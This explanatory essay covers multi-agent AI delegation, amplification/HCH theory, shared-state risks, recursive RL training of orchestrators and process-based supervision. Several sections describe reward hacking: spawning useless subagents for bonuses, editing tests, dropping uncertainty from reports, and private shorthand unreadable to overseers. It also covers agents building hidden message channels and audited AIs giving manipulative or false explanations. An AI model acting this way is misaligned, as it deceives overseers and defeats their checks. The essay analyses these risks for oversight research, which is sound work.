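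A system with no hypothesis about which passages are related could compare every passage with every other. A 100,000-word novel has 1,000 passages of 100 words, which make 499,500 pairs. At the price Zhang and colleagues use for GPT-5-mini, about 25 cents per million tokens, reading the novel once costs three cents and reading all the pairs costs about $33. If a worker can detect a theme only by reading three passages together, reading every set of three costs almost $17,000.

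## Shared files, memory and actions with side effects

When a recursive model searches a thousand stored documents, its workers only read them, so the documents stay the same throughout. In many orchestrator–subagent systems, workers can also edit a program's files, add notes to a shared memory, fill in forms on websites and run commands on servers. These changes let one worker influence another without sending it a message. The alignment proposals mostly ruled this out, and parts of their safety argument depend on that restriction.

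### What a message-only tree guarantees

In a message-only tree, nodes affect one another only through questions passed down and answers passed up. Suppose a node receives a question q, asks k subquestions and gets back the answers a₁ to aₖ. Its own answer is

a = F(q, a₁, …, aₖ)

where F stands for whatever the worker does with what it reads. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so a complete record has to include the random numbers it used. Nothing else can affect the answer.

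An operator who doubts an answer can therefore run the node again on the same inputs and get the same result. If a question comes up twice, the software can look up the first answer instead of computing it again. A reviewer can judge the node from its question and subanswers, without investigating the rest of the tree, because nothing else influenced it. Each subanswer depends only on its own question, so a ultimately depends only on q. That makes (q, a) a complete training example for distillation, where the trained model will receive only q.

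Pointers let the software reuse even more. In an example from Ought, a worker must find the length of a list. It asks whether the list is empty. If not, it asks how long the list is without its first item, and adds one. The worker never looks at the items, so the software can record these steps once and repeat them for any list.

Now let the node also read and change some shared state S, such as a folder, a database or a set of notes:

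(a, S′) = F(q, a₁, …, aₖ, S)

If one worker changes the shared state from S to S′, the next worker to use it starts from S′. Its answer may therefore depend on what any earlier worker wrote, including workers in distant parts of the tree, and on the order in which the workers ran.

### Two subagents and one file

Suppose the orchestrator comparing transit plans keeps its assumptions in a shared file, which gives the fare as $2.00. It tells subagent A to raise the fare by 10 per cent for inflation, and subagent B to add 50 cents to pay for station lifts. Each reads the fare, works out a new one and writes it to the file.

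| What happens | Fare in the file afterwards |
|---|---|
| A finishes before B reads the file | $2.70 |
| B finishes before A reads the file | $2.75 |
| Both read $2.00, and B writes last | $2.50 |
| Both read $2.00, and A writes last | $2.20 |

In every case, both subagents truthfully report that they made their change, but in the last two rows one of the changes has disappeared. Unless someone kept a copy of the old file, a reviewer who reruns B will start from a different fare and cannot reproduce what B did.

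A third subagent, C, estimates ridership using the fare in the file. C's brief mentions neither A nor B, but C's answer depends on both of them and on when C opened the file. If the developers later use C's work as training data, the same brief may appear twice with different answers, and nothing in the brief would explain the difference.

Two agents that each read once and write once can do so in six orders. For n agents there are (2n)!/2ⁿ orders, or about 4 × 10³⁰ for sixteen agents, which is too many to test exhaustively.

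A common remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent use the file at a time. This prevents the outcomes in the last two rows of the table but not those in the first two, because a lock doesn't enforce the order the orchestrator intended. Locks also limit the benefit of adding agents. If every agent needs the lock for a fifth of its working time, the group can't do more work than five agents could, however many join.

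In a message-only tree, A and B would return their proposals to the orchestrator, which would combine them. The orchestrator could still fail to account for the order of the changes, but it would have both in its context, and its decision would be recorded.

### Workers who can be asked again

Theorists had already relaxed the pure tree structure. Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* describes the simplest version, now called weak HCH, in which a worker answers one question and is not consulted again. Strong HCH, which Christiano came to prefer, lets messages contain pointers to large objects and to other workers, so a worker can ask the same assistant a follow-up question.

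Ought illustrates this with a worker who asks an assistant for the size of a football field. The worker receives the answer, 4,351 square metres, and a pointer to the version of the assistant that remembers the exchange. The worker can then ask that version "What about a soccer field?", which would make no sense to an assistant with no memory of the first question.

This resembles shared memory, but nothing stored ever changes. The version of the assistant from before the first question still exists, and anyone with a pointer to it can ask it something else. Two workers can send different follow-ups to the same version without affecting each other. The answer now depends on a history as well as a question, but the history is fixed, so a record that includes it is enough to replay the node. Language models fit this design well because software can save a conversation and continue it several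 times from the same point.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a widely used summary, instead describes strong HCH as a system in which workers message one another directly and can read and write a shared external memory. The FAQ suggests that people who do not know calculus could design a rocket this way, by building up knowledge in the memory and acting like ants in a colony. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views, though he would have put many small points differently. The difference here matters because a shared memory keeps the guarantees of a message-only tree if workers can only add to it and each reader receives a fixed version, but not if any worker can overwrite it.

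One critic saw a problem even with the version in which nothing changes. In later rounds of amplification, the assistant is more capable than the person asking the questions, who could give the whole task to one assistant and keep asking it to continue. The work would then no longer be divided, and the tree would become a single long-running agent. The designers could tell people not to do this, but the critic thought that allowing repeated questions traded some security for capability.

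Ought also considered letting workspaces persist after their first answer. A workspace might begin with "I don't know" and improve as one worker after another makes a small change. The software records which workspaces used each answer, so when an answer changes, it marks those workspaces as stale and workers update them. In the transit example, C's ridership estimate would become stale as soon as B changed the fare.

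### What each version could compute

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared the designs by complexity class in 2020 to find out which problems each could solve in principle. A complexity class groups problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the input gets longer. Hubinger modeled the person as an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as n², and assumed that training works perfectly. A design "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, the person has some strategy that leads the trained model to the right answer.

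| Class | Problems in it | Proposal shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Plain imitation of a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification with weak HCH |
| NEXP | Solutions can be checked in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by any algorithm that always finishes | Amplification with strong HCH |

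These are lower bounds, so a proposal may be able to do more. Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH reached only PSPACE. He raised the bound to EXP in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, after deciding that an argument he had used for another proposal also applied to weak HCH.

Both proofs have the tree imitate a Turing machine. In the first, each worker receives the machine's entire memory, carries out one step and passes the new memory on. The memory must fit inside a question, which limits its size. In the second, a worker gets a much smaller question, such as what symbol is in cell j after step i. The worker asks for the position of the machine's head, the machine's state and the symbol in cell j after step i − 1. If the head was at another cell, the symbol is unchanged. Otherwise, the worker applies the machine's rule. The number of steps can be enormous because it takes little room to write down.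 For example, 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

As printed, the second proof mistakenly returns the old symbol for a cell that the machine has just overwritten. The worker already has the information to work out the new symbol, so the result still holds.

The same construction shows how valuable a cache is. Each question leads to two more about the previous step, so tracing a hundred steps would take about 10³⁰ questions at the lowest level. But there are only about 20,000 distinct questions, because the machine can't move more than a hundred cells in either direction. With a cache, each needs to be answered only once, provided the answers don't depend on a shared state that keeps changing.

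In strong HCH, workers can store the machine's memory as a chain of cells, each with pointers to its neighbours. A worker looks at one cell at a time, so the memory can grow without limit while every message stays short. This expands the class of problems amplification can solve from EXP to R, using only pointers to fixed data. As far as these results go, letting workers overwrite shared files does not expand the range of problems a tree could solve.

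It is unclear how much these proofs tell us about real systems. One commenter observed that people can solve small puzzles from a very hard complexity class but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. Another argued that no physical machine could match the perfectly trained model in these proofs, so safety arguments about that model may not apply to anything people build. Someone replied that researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

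### Acting on a world that changes

A tree of workers that only returns an answer can leave any action to whoever asked, but an agent that books a flight or repairs a server has to act as it works. Ought thought that workers could safely treat a Wikipedia search as a fixed lookup if the articles change slowly compared with the task. But every message in a conversation with a user changes the situation, and a computer may keep its files from one worker to the next. If all the workers could act directly on the conversation or the computer, they would interfere with each other.

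Ought proposed two ways around this. In one, workers access the outside system through a pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who passes it on loses it, and using it produces a new pointer. The orchestrator could hand the fare file to A, get it back, and then hand it to B. The order would be visible in the tree, but A and B could no longer work at the same time.

The other method leaves all actions to the top level. The tree receives a transcript of everything so far and returns the next action. The software carries out that action, adds the result to the transcript and runs the whole tree again, so a task with fifty actions needs fifty runs. Persistent workspaces would reduce the computation, because workers would need to redo only the parts affected by the new observation.

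Side effects also complicate the methods for making workers more reliable. Three copies of a worker can safely vote on the next move in a puzzle, but if each copy pays an invoice, the supplier gets paid three times. Christiano's voting scheme avoids this because the copies only propose actions, and the group then chooses one. Replaying a worker is likewise safe if it only wrote a paragraph, but if it sent an email, the replay sends the email again.

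Restarting Anthropic's research agents after an error was expensive and annoyed users, so the developers built a system that saved regular checkpoints and could resume from the point of failure. Software updates posed a similar problem because they might arrive when an agent was halfway through its work. The developers therefore ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one.

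### Passing files instead of retelling reports

Details can get lost or change when a subagent reports to an orchestrator, which then retells the report in its answer. To avoid this, Anthropic recommends that subagents save some of their results as files in an external system and send the orchestrator only a short reference. It says this works particularly well for code, reports and data visualisations. The orchestrator also uses fewer tokens because it does not have to copy out long documents.

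These references are pointers in Ought's sense as long as the files don't change. A reference to "the latest cost table" may mean something different tomorrow. Developers can let agents share files and still keep most of the guarantees of a message-only tree if every reference names a fixed version, such as "version 3 of the cost table", and every change creates a new version. An agent's record then has to list the versions the agent read.

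Anthropic does not report how much the files contributed to its 90.2 per cent gain, which was for the whole system, including more tokens and a different arrangement of models. It did measure the effect of another kind of shared writing, a tool description. One agent tried out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote the tool's description to warn of the problems it had found. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time.

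In this case, one agent changed a tool description that many others would read, and they all benefited. A wrong description would have spread in the same way, and Anthropic warns that bad tool descriptions can send agents down completely wrong paths. The testing agent had the advantage of being able to check its description against the tool's behaviour before other agents relied on it. A note in a shared memory about what a customer prefers or why a project failed is much harder to check.

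Persistent changes also affect how developers judge the work. For agents that change a system over many steps, Anthropic had more success checking whether they reached the right final state than evaluating every step, since different agents may take different valid routes. For complex jobs, it suggests checking the state at several points. This is a sensible way to find out whether a job got done, but it is closer to judging outcomes than to supervising the process, and being able to supervise the process was one of the main attractions of dividing the work.

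### Sixteen agents in one repository

The 16 agents that wrote Anthropic's C compiler shared a repository, which stores every version of every file, as programmers working on the same code usually do. The researcher Nicholas Carlini puts the cost of the model use at $20,000, or about 20 cents per line, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The compiler can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three types of processor. The work took two weeks with minimal supervision, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

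The agents coordinated through Git, which lets each worker change a private copy of the files and then merge the changes into the shared version. If A and B had both edited the line with the fare, Git would have reported a conflict for somebody to resolve, rather than silently losing one of the changes. But Git compares only text, so it can miss changes that conflict in meaning. If A converts all existing fares from dollars to cents while B adds a new file that assumes dollars, the two changes merge without a reported conflict and the program is wrong.

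Ars Technica's article also credits Carlini with several techniques for keeping the agents productive, including time limits and the use of GCC, a long-established C compiler, to make parallel work easier. When Linux built with the new compiler fails to start, sixteen agents may all try to fix the same fault. But if GCC compiles most of the files and the new compiler only a few, the failure probably comes from those few, and each agent can take a different set.

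Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed. In a blog entry, sahilds1 (2026) adds that the compiler can handle large programs such as the database SQLite but lacks a 16-bit x86 compiler, one of the limitations Carlini could not fix.

The project shows that agents can share a repository for two weeks and produce something that works. It doesn't show how much the sharing contributed, since one agent with $20,000 to spend might also have made substantial progress. Merging did not stop agents from damaging work already in the repository, either here or in the Bun port.

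### Channels nobody planned

In these projects, the developers chose what the agents would share, but agents could also create shared state themselves. For example, a developer might run 1,000 agents that are meant to be isolated from one another but can all read and write to the same outside system. If one agent leaves a message there and others reply, they have created a message board that nobody planned.

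What an agent did could have depended on messages from any of the other 999, so a developer who believes the agents are separate and reads only that agent's instructions and output may miss part of the cause. Rerunning the agent without the board could produce different behaviour. Agreement between the agents would also be much weaker evidence than agreement between workers who had never been in contact.

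Subagents that summarise documents may have little reason to set up such a channel. Still, a developer who describes a tree as message-only has to make sure the software blocks every other route, and agents that can run programs and reach outside systems have many places to leave a message.

### What tests can correct

Even so, there is a good case for giving workers tools. A tree of people who can only talk may reach a persuasive but false conclusion, and nobody in it can find out that it is false. In the debate over Wentworth's criticism of HCH, one participant suggested that the tree was so vulnerable to persuasive nonsense because it lacked frequent experiments, and asked whether people in a science laboratory would do better. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if the workers could run experiments.

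Tests are particularly useful against obfuscated arguments, whose flaw no one can find. If such an argument concludes that a program works, running the program can show that it doesn't, without anyone finding the flaw. If each test exposes a faulty program half the time, and the tests miss faults independently, a faulty program has only about one chance in a thousand of passing ten of them. More discussion among copies of the same model would probably be much less reliable, because the copies share many errors.

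Workers can run many tests without giving up the guarantees of a message-only tree if the software starts each test from a fresh copy of the program and its data, then deletes the copy afterwards. The result then depends only on the versions of the program, the test and the data, so anyone can repeat it. But two subagents that test against the same live database may get failures that neither can reproduce.

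Tests have limits that better software does not remove. Wentworth expected that people in a tree would unintentionally tend to avoid experiments that might prove them wrong, or to blame a bad result on some other part of the tree. A subagent that can edit the test as well as the program can avoid a bad result even more easily, by changing the test. Developers can prevent this by giving agents read-only access to the tests that check their work. For some questions, a decisive experiment is impractical. To find out which of two transit plans it should build, for example, a city would have to build both.

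### What happens to the safety argument

The case against shared state concerns the alignment claim more than the capability claim. In a message-only tree, every worker can follow the same instruction to return whatever would most help the agent that asked. Ought points out that the right behaviour is less clear once a worker's changes can affect distant parts of the tree without passing through that agent. If A tidies up the file of assumptions, the change may help the orchestrator but ruin C's calculation. To act well, A has to know who else uses the file and what they expect to find there, so its subtask is far from self-contained.

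Every ordinary program has its own conventions about who may alter what. In a tree of copies that share files, the initial agent would have to know such conventions already. Christiano thought this was a reason to have no mutable data at all, since the initial agent would then need only a rough idea of what an accurate and helpful answer is.

Shared state also undermines the plan to search a node's possible inputs for attacks. Under Christiano's stricter limit of 10⁸ inputs, a node can read roughly ten words. If it also reads ten words from a shared file, the number of possible inputs rises to 10¹⁶, and a search that would have taken a team one year would take 100 million years.

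In the house search, the narrow tree kept the seller's false flood warning from spreading because the worker who read it could return only a mark. If the workers share a notes file, that worker can copy the warning into it. All the other workers may then read the warning, including those who make the final comparisons, so the narrow answers no longer protect the buyer.

How much of the argument still holds depends on what the subagents can change. If they save their results as fixed versions and run tests in disposable copies, a reviewer can still trace every influence on an answer, though there will be more to trace. If only the orchestrator can send emails or change the live system, all dangerous actions go through it. These advantages are lost if subagents can freely edit the same files, memory and outside systems, and an assurance that each subagent is trustworthy by itself is then much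 weaker evidence of how they will behave together.

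## Training a model on its own delegated work

Developers often build an orchestrator–subagent system around a fixed model. They can rewrite the prompts without training the model on the tasks it divides. In the amplification scheme, delegated work also produces training data for the next version of the model. Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that models trained to start and coordinate their own copies would replace prompts with hand-written roles for each agent. Several groups have since published such models, though most train them for a different purpose than Christiano and colleagues intended.

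### Five puzzles and a hand-written expert

Christiano and colleagues ran all the parts of their training cycle at the same time. An expert, H, answered some questions with help from X, the model in training. A second model, H′, learned to take H's place from records of this work. H′ then answered many more questions with X's help, and X trained on those answers.

H has to provide new examples throughout training because X gives different subanswers as it improves, and H′ has to learn how H would respond to them.

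The researchers tried this on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a rule sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after k applications of the rule. To find where item x is after 13 applications, H asks X where x is after six and gets y. H then asks where y is after six more, gets z, and looks up where the rule sends z. By then, X should have learned to answer six-application questions directly, so H needs only two answers from it. Without distillation, each of those questions would lead to further questions, for a total of 13 lookups.

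In the other puzzles, the model had to find the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern, the label of a point's group, and the shortest distance between two points in a network.

Christiano and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on correct answers, which is ordinary supervised learning. Compared with this, amplification learned the puzzles with at most a modest slowdown, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed far less help from an expert, consulting H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers. At a minute each, 24,000 decisions would take a person 400 hours, and ten million answers would take over 80 working years.

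Mistakes build up from level to level. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and that system needed several correct answers from X to get one larger question right. Suppose X correctly answers 99 per cent of questions about two applications of the rule, and each doubling of the number of applications requires two correct subanswers. If the errors are independent and X copies the amplified system perfectly, it will correctly answer about 85 per cent of questions about 32 applications. In the experiments, the loss of accuracy at each level was slight.

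The results show that a model can learn from its own divided work over many rounds when the expert divides every question correctly. They provide almost no evidence about natural language, because the inputs were sets of at most 128 statements, each two to eight symbols long, with a vocabulary of at most about 30 symbols. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more examples from the expert, and thought H′ might have to be a high-quality language model. Designers would also have to choose training questions that cover all the subquestions an expert might ask, which is easy for a permutation and much harder for a transit plan.

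### One model at every node

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train language models to delegate. The model attempts a task, the software scores the attempt, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The model works by writing Python code, as in Zhang and colleagues' recursive system, and can call a function that starts a fresh copy of itself on a subtask. That copy can start further copies, and several can run at the same time.

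Each node gets its own reward:

R = s + λ(s₁ + … + sₘ)/m

Here s is the node's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and s₁ to sₘ are the successes of its children, the m subagents it started. The number λ determines how much good delegation counts. A node with no children gets just s.

Suppose the bonus weight λ is 0.4 and a node solves its task after two of its three children succeed. Its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. If the node fails but two of its three children succeed, it gets about 0.27. A node that solves the task alone gets 1, so the bonus favours delegation even when the node doesn't need it. Gandhi and colleagues recommend the bonus only when a model delegates too little at first, and they used it for only one of their three main kinds of task.

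The bonus depends on the share of children that succeed. When the researchers rewarded the number of successful children instead, in a separate experiment, the model learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. At 0.4 points per child, ten trivial successes would earn 4 points, compared with 1 for solving the actual task. The success rate fell sharply after about 40 training steps.

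The software runs each task eight times and compares a node's reward with the average reward of the top nodes in the other seven runs. Training encourages what the node did if its reward was above that average and discourages it if below. A tree usually has many more nodes near the bottom, so the researchers give each level the same total weight. If every tree had one node at the top, three below it and sixteen at the bottom, the top node would count sixteen times as much as a bottom one.

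Both choices helped. On crafting tasks, the full method had a success rate of 89 per cent after 100 training steps. Removing the weighting lowered this to 75 per cent, giving every subagent the top node's reward lowered it to 79 per cent, and doing both lowered it to 61 per cent.

Rewarding subagents individually requires a way to judge each one's work. In the crafting tasks, the software can check whether a subagent made the right item. For long documents and web research, Gandhi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge each subagent's result.

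### What the trained trees could do

The single agents in this table also went through reinforcement learning on the same kinds of task. The times cover only tasks where both agents had some success.

| Task | Single agent's score | Recursive agent's score | Single agent's time | Recursive agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% | 100% | 6.6 s | 8.8 s |
| Crafting, medium | 87% | 98% | 38.1 s | 20.9 s |
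| Crafting, hard | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |
| Questions about long transcripts | 0.203 out of 1 | 0.320 out of 1 | 12.6 s | 175.4 s |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s | 233.0 s |

In the crafting game, making one item may require ingredients that the agent must make first. The agents trained only on items that needed four to six levels of crafting, while hard items needed seven to nine. The recursive agent solved most of the hard items, delegating up to ten levels deep although training had stopped at six. Untrained models had often done worse with a second level of delegation, so training may be what makes deep recursion useful, though the tasks were different.

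The recursive agent took nearly three times as many steps as the single agent on hard items but finished 2.5 times faster, because most of its subagents ran in parallel. It also did well when Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent 25 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked. The single agent still solved only 48 per cent of the hard items, and it used about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. This test addresses the usual objection about unequal budgets better than most published comparisons do.

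These subtasks are also unusually close to what the factored cognition hypothesis requires. A subagent's brief can be just a list of items to make, with no mention of what they are for, and each node had at most 25 steps. But the game supplies the division, since an agent can look up a recipe and see the ingredients and how many levels of crafting an item needs. As with MAKER, success is therefore weak evidence that the models could have found the division themselves. All the subagents also share one inventory, so one may use up materials that another needs.

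The transcripts record games of Dungeons & Dragons and are at least 55,000 tokens long, but the models had a window of only 32,000 tokens during training. The recursive agent learned to split a transcript into pieces and give them to subagents, nearly always using a single layer of subagents. The single agent could not read the whole text, so it learned to rely on quick keyword searches. In the final test it had a window of 256,000 tokens but used only about 15,000 on a typical question that both agents got at least partly right. The experiment therefore shows that delegation lets a model train on documents too long for its window, but not that the recursive agent would beat a single agent that had learned to read the whole transcript.

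The research questions form chains in which one search depends on the result of another, and only 1.6 per cent of the subagents ran at the same time as others. The recursive agent got 20 of the 50 test questions right and the single agent got 12, but on questions that both answered, the recursive agent took 18 times as long and used 28 times as many tokens. Gandhi and colleagues ran the repeated-attempts comparison only for crafting and transcripts, so the gain on research may come largely from extra computation. In a simpler test, where the agent had to find one relevant email, recursion sped up learning at first but the single agent caught up.

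### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a system that trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator receives their reports in the same way as search results. A wrong final answer may come from a bad plan or a bad subagent. According to the paper, training the orchestrator and subagents together makes it hard to tell which caused the error and can make training unstable. To save computation, the orchestrator trains first with small subagents and later with larger ones.

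Its reward has three parts:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The first part of the reward, r_parallel, encourages the orchestrator to start subagents. Without it, the orchestrator may settle into doing everything itself, which the developers call serial collapse. But the orchestrator can also get this reward by starting subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part, r_finish, depends on how many subagents complete their subtasks. The last part, r_perf, depends on the quality of the final answer.

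Both bonuses shrink to zero during training. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), explains that the orchestrator then can't keep earning rewards by adding unnecessary work. By the end, it has a reason to delegate only if doing so improves the answer or saves time. The survey also says that Moonshot AI has not published enough about its data and methods for others to reproduce the training.

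Saving time matters because the system limits critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the longest-running subagent in each parallel group. If three parallel subagents take 10, 12 and 40 steps, and the orchestrator takes one, the total is 41 critical steps. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents reduces this to 21, but the agents do just as much work, so the limit controls waiting time and not total computation.

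On BrowseComp, the web-search test, the swarm scored 78.4 per cent and a single agent scored 60.6. On WideSearch, which requires collecting large sets of facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The largest relative gain, from 41.6 to 58.3, was on a test that Moonshot AI had built to suit parallel work.

A much simpler change achieves most of the BrowseComp gain. When the single agent discarded its history each time its window filled up, it scored 74.9 per cent, 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm could also do much more work, because its orchestrator had at most 15 steps on BrowseComp but each subagent had up to 100. Moonshot AI compares the swarm with single agents, not with an untrained orchestrator leading the same subagents, so the scores do not show how much the training added.

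According to Kimi, the original version of the system ran up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* describes a later version with up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, based on the same kind of training.

### From a team back to one model

Both methods make the trained model better at delegating, but it still cannot answer a question without its subagents, so neither method distils a tree in the sense that Christiano and colleagues meant.

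*AgentArk* (2026) describes the opposite approach, training one model to reproduce the reasoning of several agents so that a user pays to run only one. It reports that distillation helped smaller models approximate complex reasoning, particularly when a separate model scored individual steps during training.

*SearchSwarm* (2026) keeps the delegation but teaches it by imitation. Its developers first wrote prompts to guide a model through dividing research tasks, briefing subagents and combining their findings with citations. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on records of that work. On research tests, the trained model competed with others more than ten times its size. The training also helped it when it worked alone, and amplification depends on an effect like this.

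*The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) comes closest to running the full cycle with language models. Several models work together, each trains on the group's output, and the improved models then work together again. The researchers tested seven collaboration methods and three distillation methods on 15 datasets. The individual models improved by an average of 8.0 per cent and the groups by 14.9 per cent.

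These gains are encouraging but only indirect evidence for amplification. The method covers many kinds of collaboration, which need not involve dividing a task, and the models may have improved partly by learning information that other models in the group already had. An average improvement also does not show whether later rounds helped as much as the first, or how soon the gains would stop.

Researchers have run the full cycle over many rounds on the 2018 puzzles, with a reliable program as the expert, and in groups of language models with no trusted expert. None of these projects had people break down open-ended questions and then used several rounds of distillation on the results. In OpenAI's book summary project, people judged the work at each level, but there was no distillation.

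### Copying a process or rewarding a result

Amplification is meant for questions such as choosing between two transit designs, where nobody can score the final answer and X has to learn from the expert's judgment. The recursive agents and Kimi's swarm learned mainly from tasks with checkable answers. Their results are good evidence that training can improve delegation, but only on tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning would also have had a score to learn from.

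The two approaches can overlap. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many applications would learn a reward function from the amplified system, an expert with assistants, and then train X to maximise it. Gandhi and colleagues' use of GPT-5-mini as a judge is a little like this, but the judge is a single model without a trusted person guiding it. Imitation also offers no protection if the process it copies is untrustworthy. *SearchSwarm*'s model learned from the work of another language model, and if that model tended to exaggerate its sources' claims, *SearchSwarm*'s model probably learned to do so too.

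Still, outcome reward, unlike imitation, reinforces any change that raises the reward. The useless subagents in both projects show how quickly a model can change the way it divides work in response. The messages that nodes send each other could change in the same way.

Suppose a subagent estimates that a tram line will cost $2 billion but finds that similar lines have cost from $1 billion to $4 billion. If the orchestrator writes vague recommendations whenever it sees such a range, and those recommendations score badly, training will favour subagents that report $2 billion and leave out the range. The scores may rise, but anyone who reads the reports won't know how uncertain the figure is. A model that imitates a careful expert would include the range, as the expert would.

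The messages could also become hard to read. Gandhi and colleagues' system trains one model as both sender and receiver, and on two of the three main tasks a subagent can return any Python object. If a private shorthand worked slightly better than plain English, training would favour it, because the reward formula has no term for clarity or honesty. Kimi's formula has none either, but its subagents are frozen, so training can change only the orchestrator's instructions to them. That leaves less room for a shorthand to develop.

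A judge rewards a subagent whenever its work looks successful, even if it isn't. The delegation bonus then rewards the parent too, which gives it less incentive to expose the mistake. At λ = 0.4 this effect is limited where the parent's own answer is scored reliably, because the bonus adds at most 0.4 and the parent loses a full point if a bad subanswer makes it fail. But if the same judge also scores the parent, one persuasive error could earn both of them full marks.

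Researchers could test these predictions with the systems they already have. They could collect subagents' reports from before and after training and give both sets to an outside model that took no part in the training. If the later reports help the orchestrator more but the outside model less, the subagents have begun to write in a way that only their own system can use. Supervising each step might prevent this, but only if the supervisor can still understand the messages.

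## Whether divided work is easier to oversee

When an orchestrator sends out subagents to study a transit plan, a reviewer can read the briefs and reports and look for where something went wrong. An agent that works alone also leaves a log, but the log isn't divided into claims that a reviewer can check separately. The briefs and reports help only if they reflect the thinking that produced the answer.

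### Judging the steps instead of the result

People can trust a system because they have seen it succeed before or because they understand how it works. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same sort of reason, by supervising the process and judging whether each step is the right thing to do.

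In Ought's example, someone wants to know whether iron supplements will help them. They first clarify the question and search for studies. For each study, they ask whether the participants were similar to them, whether it was a randomised trial, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. They discard the studies that fail and combine the rest. If none are left, they loosen the question and search again. A reviewer can check any of these steps without waiting to find out whether the supplements worked.

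Ought saw two advantages in this over training systems on results. Some important tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over decades, produce no results to learn from until it is too late. Training on results also gives a system an incentive to make the measurements look good, for example by tampering with the sensors that produce them.

Having several parts does not make a system process-based. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi, has three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of the game. But its developers trained all three together to win, so this network need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret. The same could be true of an orchestrator and subagents that learn together from the final score.

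Ought expected strong pressure toward end-to-end training, because it can almost always improve a system on any single measure. The system's parts then lose their separate meanings. End-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. A process-based system might withstand this pressure if any change that raised the score but blurred a part's role were rejected. Ought admitted that this was a much narrower hope.

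The method has worked in mathematics. In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a model trained to judge each step of a solution was much more reliable than one trained to judge by the final answer. OpenAI did not know how far the result would extend to other subjects. A step in a calculation is either valid or not, while two careful people may disagree about whether a study's participants were similar enough.

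### Thinking between the steps

The essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* objects that developers using this approach can make sure an AI prints its proposed steps, but can only hope that the printouts describe all the thinking that matters. In its example, an AI working on cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars, repeatedly thinks for a while, prints a proposed step and carries it out, and a person audits some of the printouts. In one version of the scheme, the AI could think unobserved for five hours and then propose a single email.

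The audits also train the AI to write proposals that look good to the auditor. According to the essay, the AI's explanations will probably become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and even false where the auditor cannot check them. The essay describes this as much less dangerous than manipulating people into helping the AI escape. It also acknowledges that the scheme removes one danger, because training never rewards the AI for the effects of its actions on the outside world.

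Developers could limit unobserved thinking, an approach Ought also favoured. According to the essay, this would make the AI safer, but such an AI probably couldn't do much useful work. The objection therefore applies mainly to systems that give large pieces of work to a few strong copies. A subagent that works for the equivalent of sixteen human hours can do far more that never appears in its report than one with a ten-minute task.

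Small steps make another problem worse, though. An auditor who sees only one step can't judge an action that depends on everything before it without redoing much of the project. An AI trained on these audits would learn to avoid such actions even when they are right. According to the essay, this will make advanced systems much less capable, though it may have no effect on the weaker systems of its time, or even improve them.

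### Christiano's case for readable agents

In the July 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano called language-model agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He was referring to agents whose parts do tasks people can understand and exchange messages people can read. He excluded systems that developers optimise end to end.

When such an agent pursues a goal, the model predicts at every step what a person would do or approve of. Christiano expected even the models of that time to avoid subplans that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to reduce the goal to something measurable, which leaves less room for reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. He thought agents might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

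He also argued that if dividing the work makes agents more capable, developers can reach any given level of capability with weaker models. He thought that greater complexity and more end-to-end training made a model more likely to learn to deceive its developers, so weaker models joined by human-designed interfaces would be safer. Readable parts would also make it easier to see what a system was doing and to intervene.

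One reader replied that developers would stop building agents this way and instead train them by reinforcement learning on long tasks in complicated environments, and that the planning would then move inside the model, where nobody could read it. The reader thought training models to give short answers already pushed them in this direction, and expected the models' written reasoning to become less faithful as they improved.

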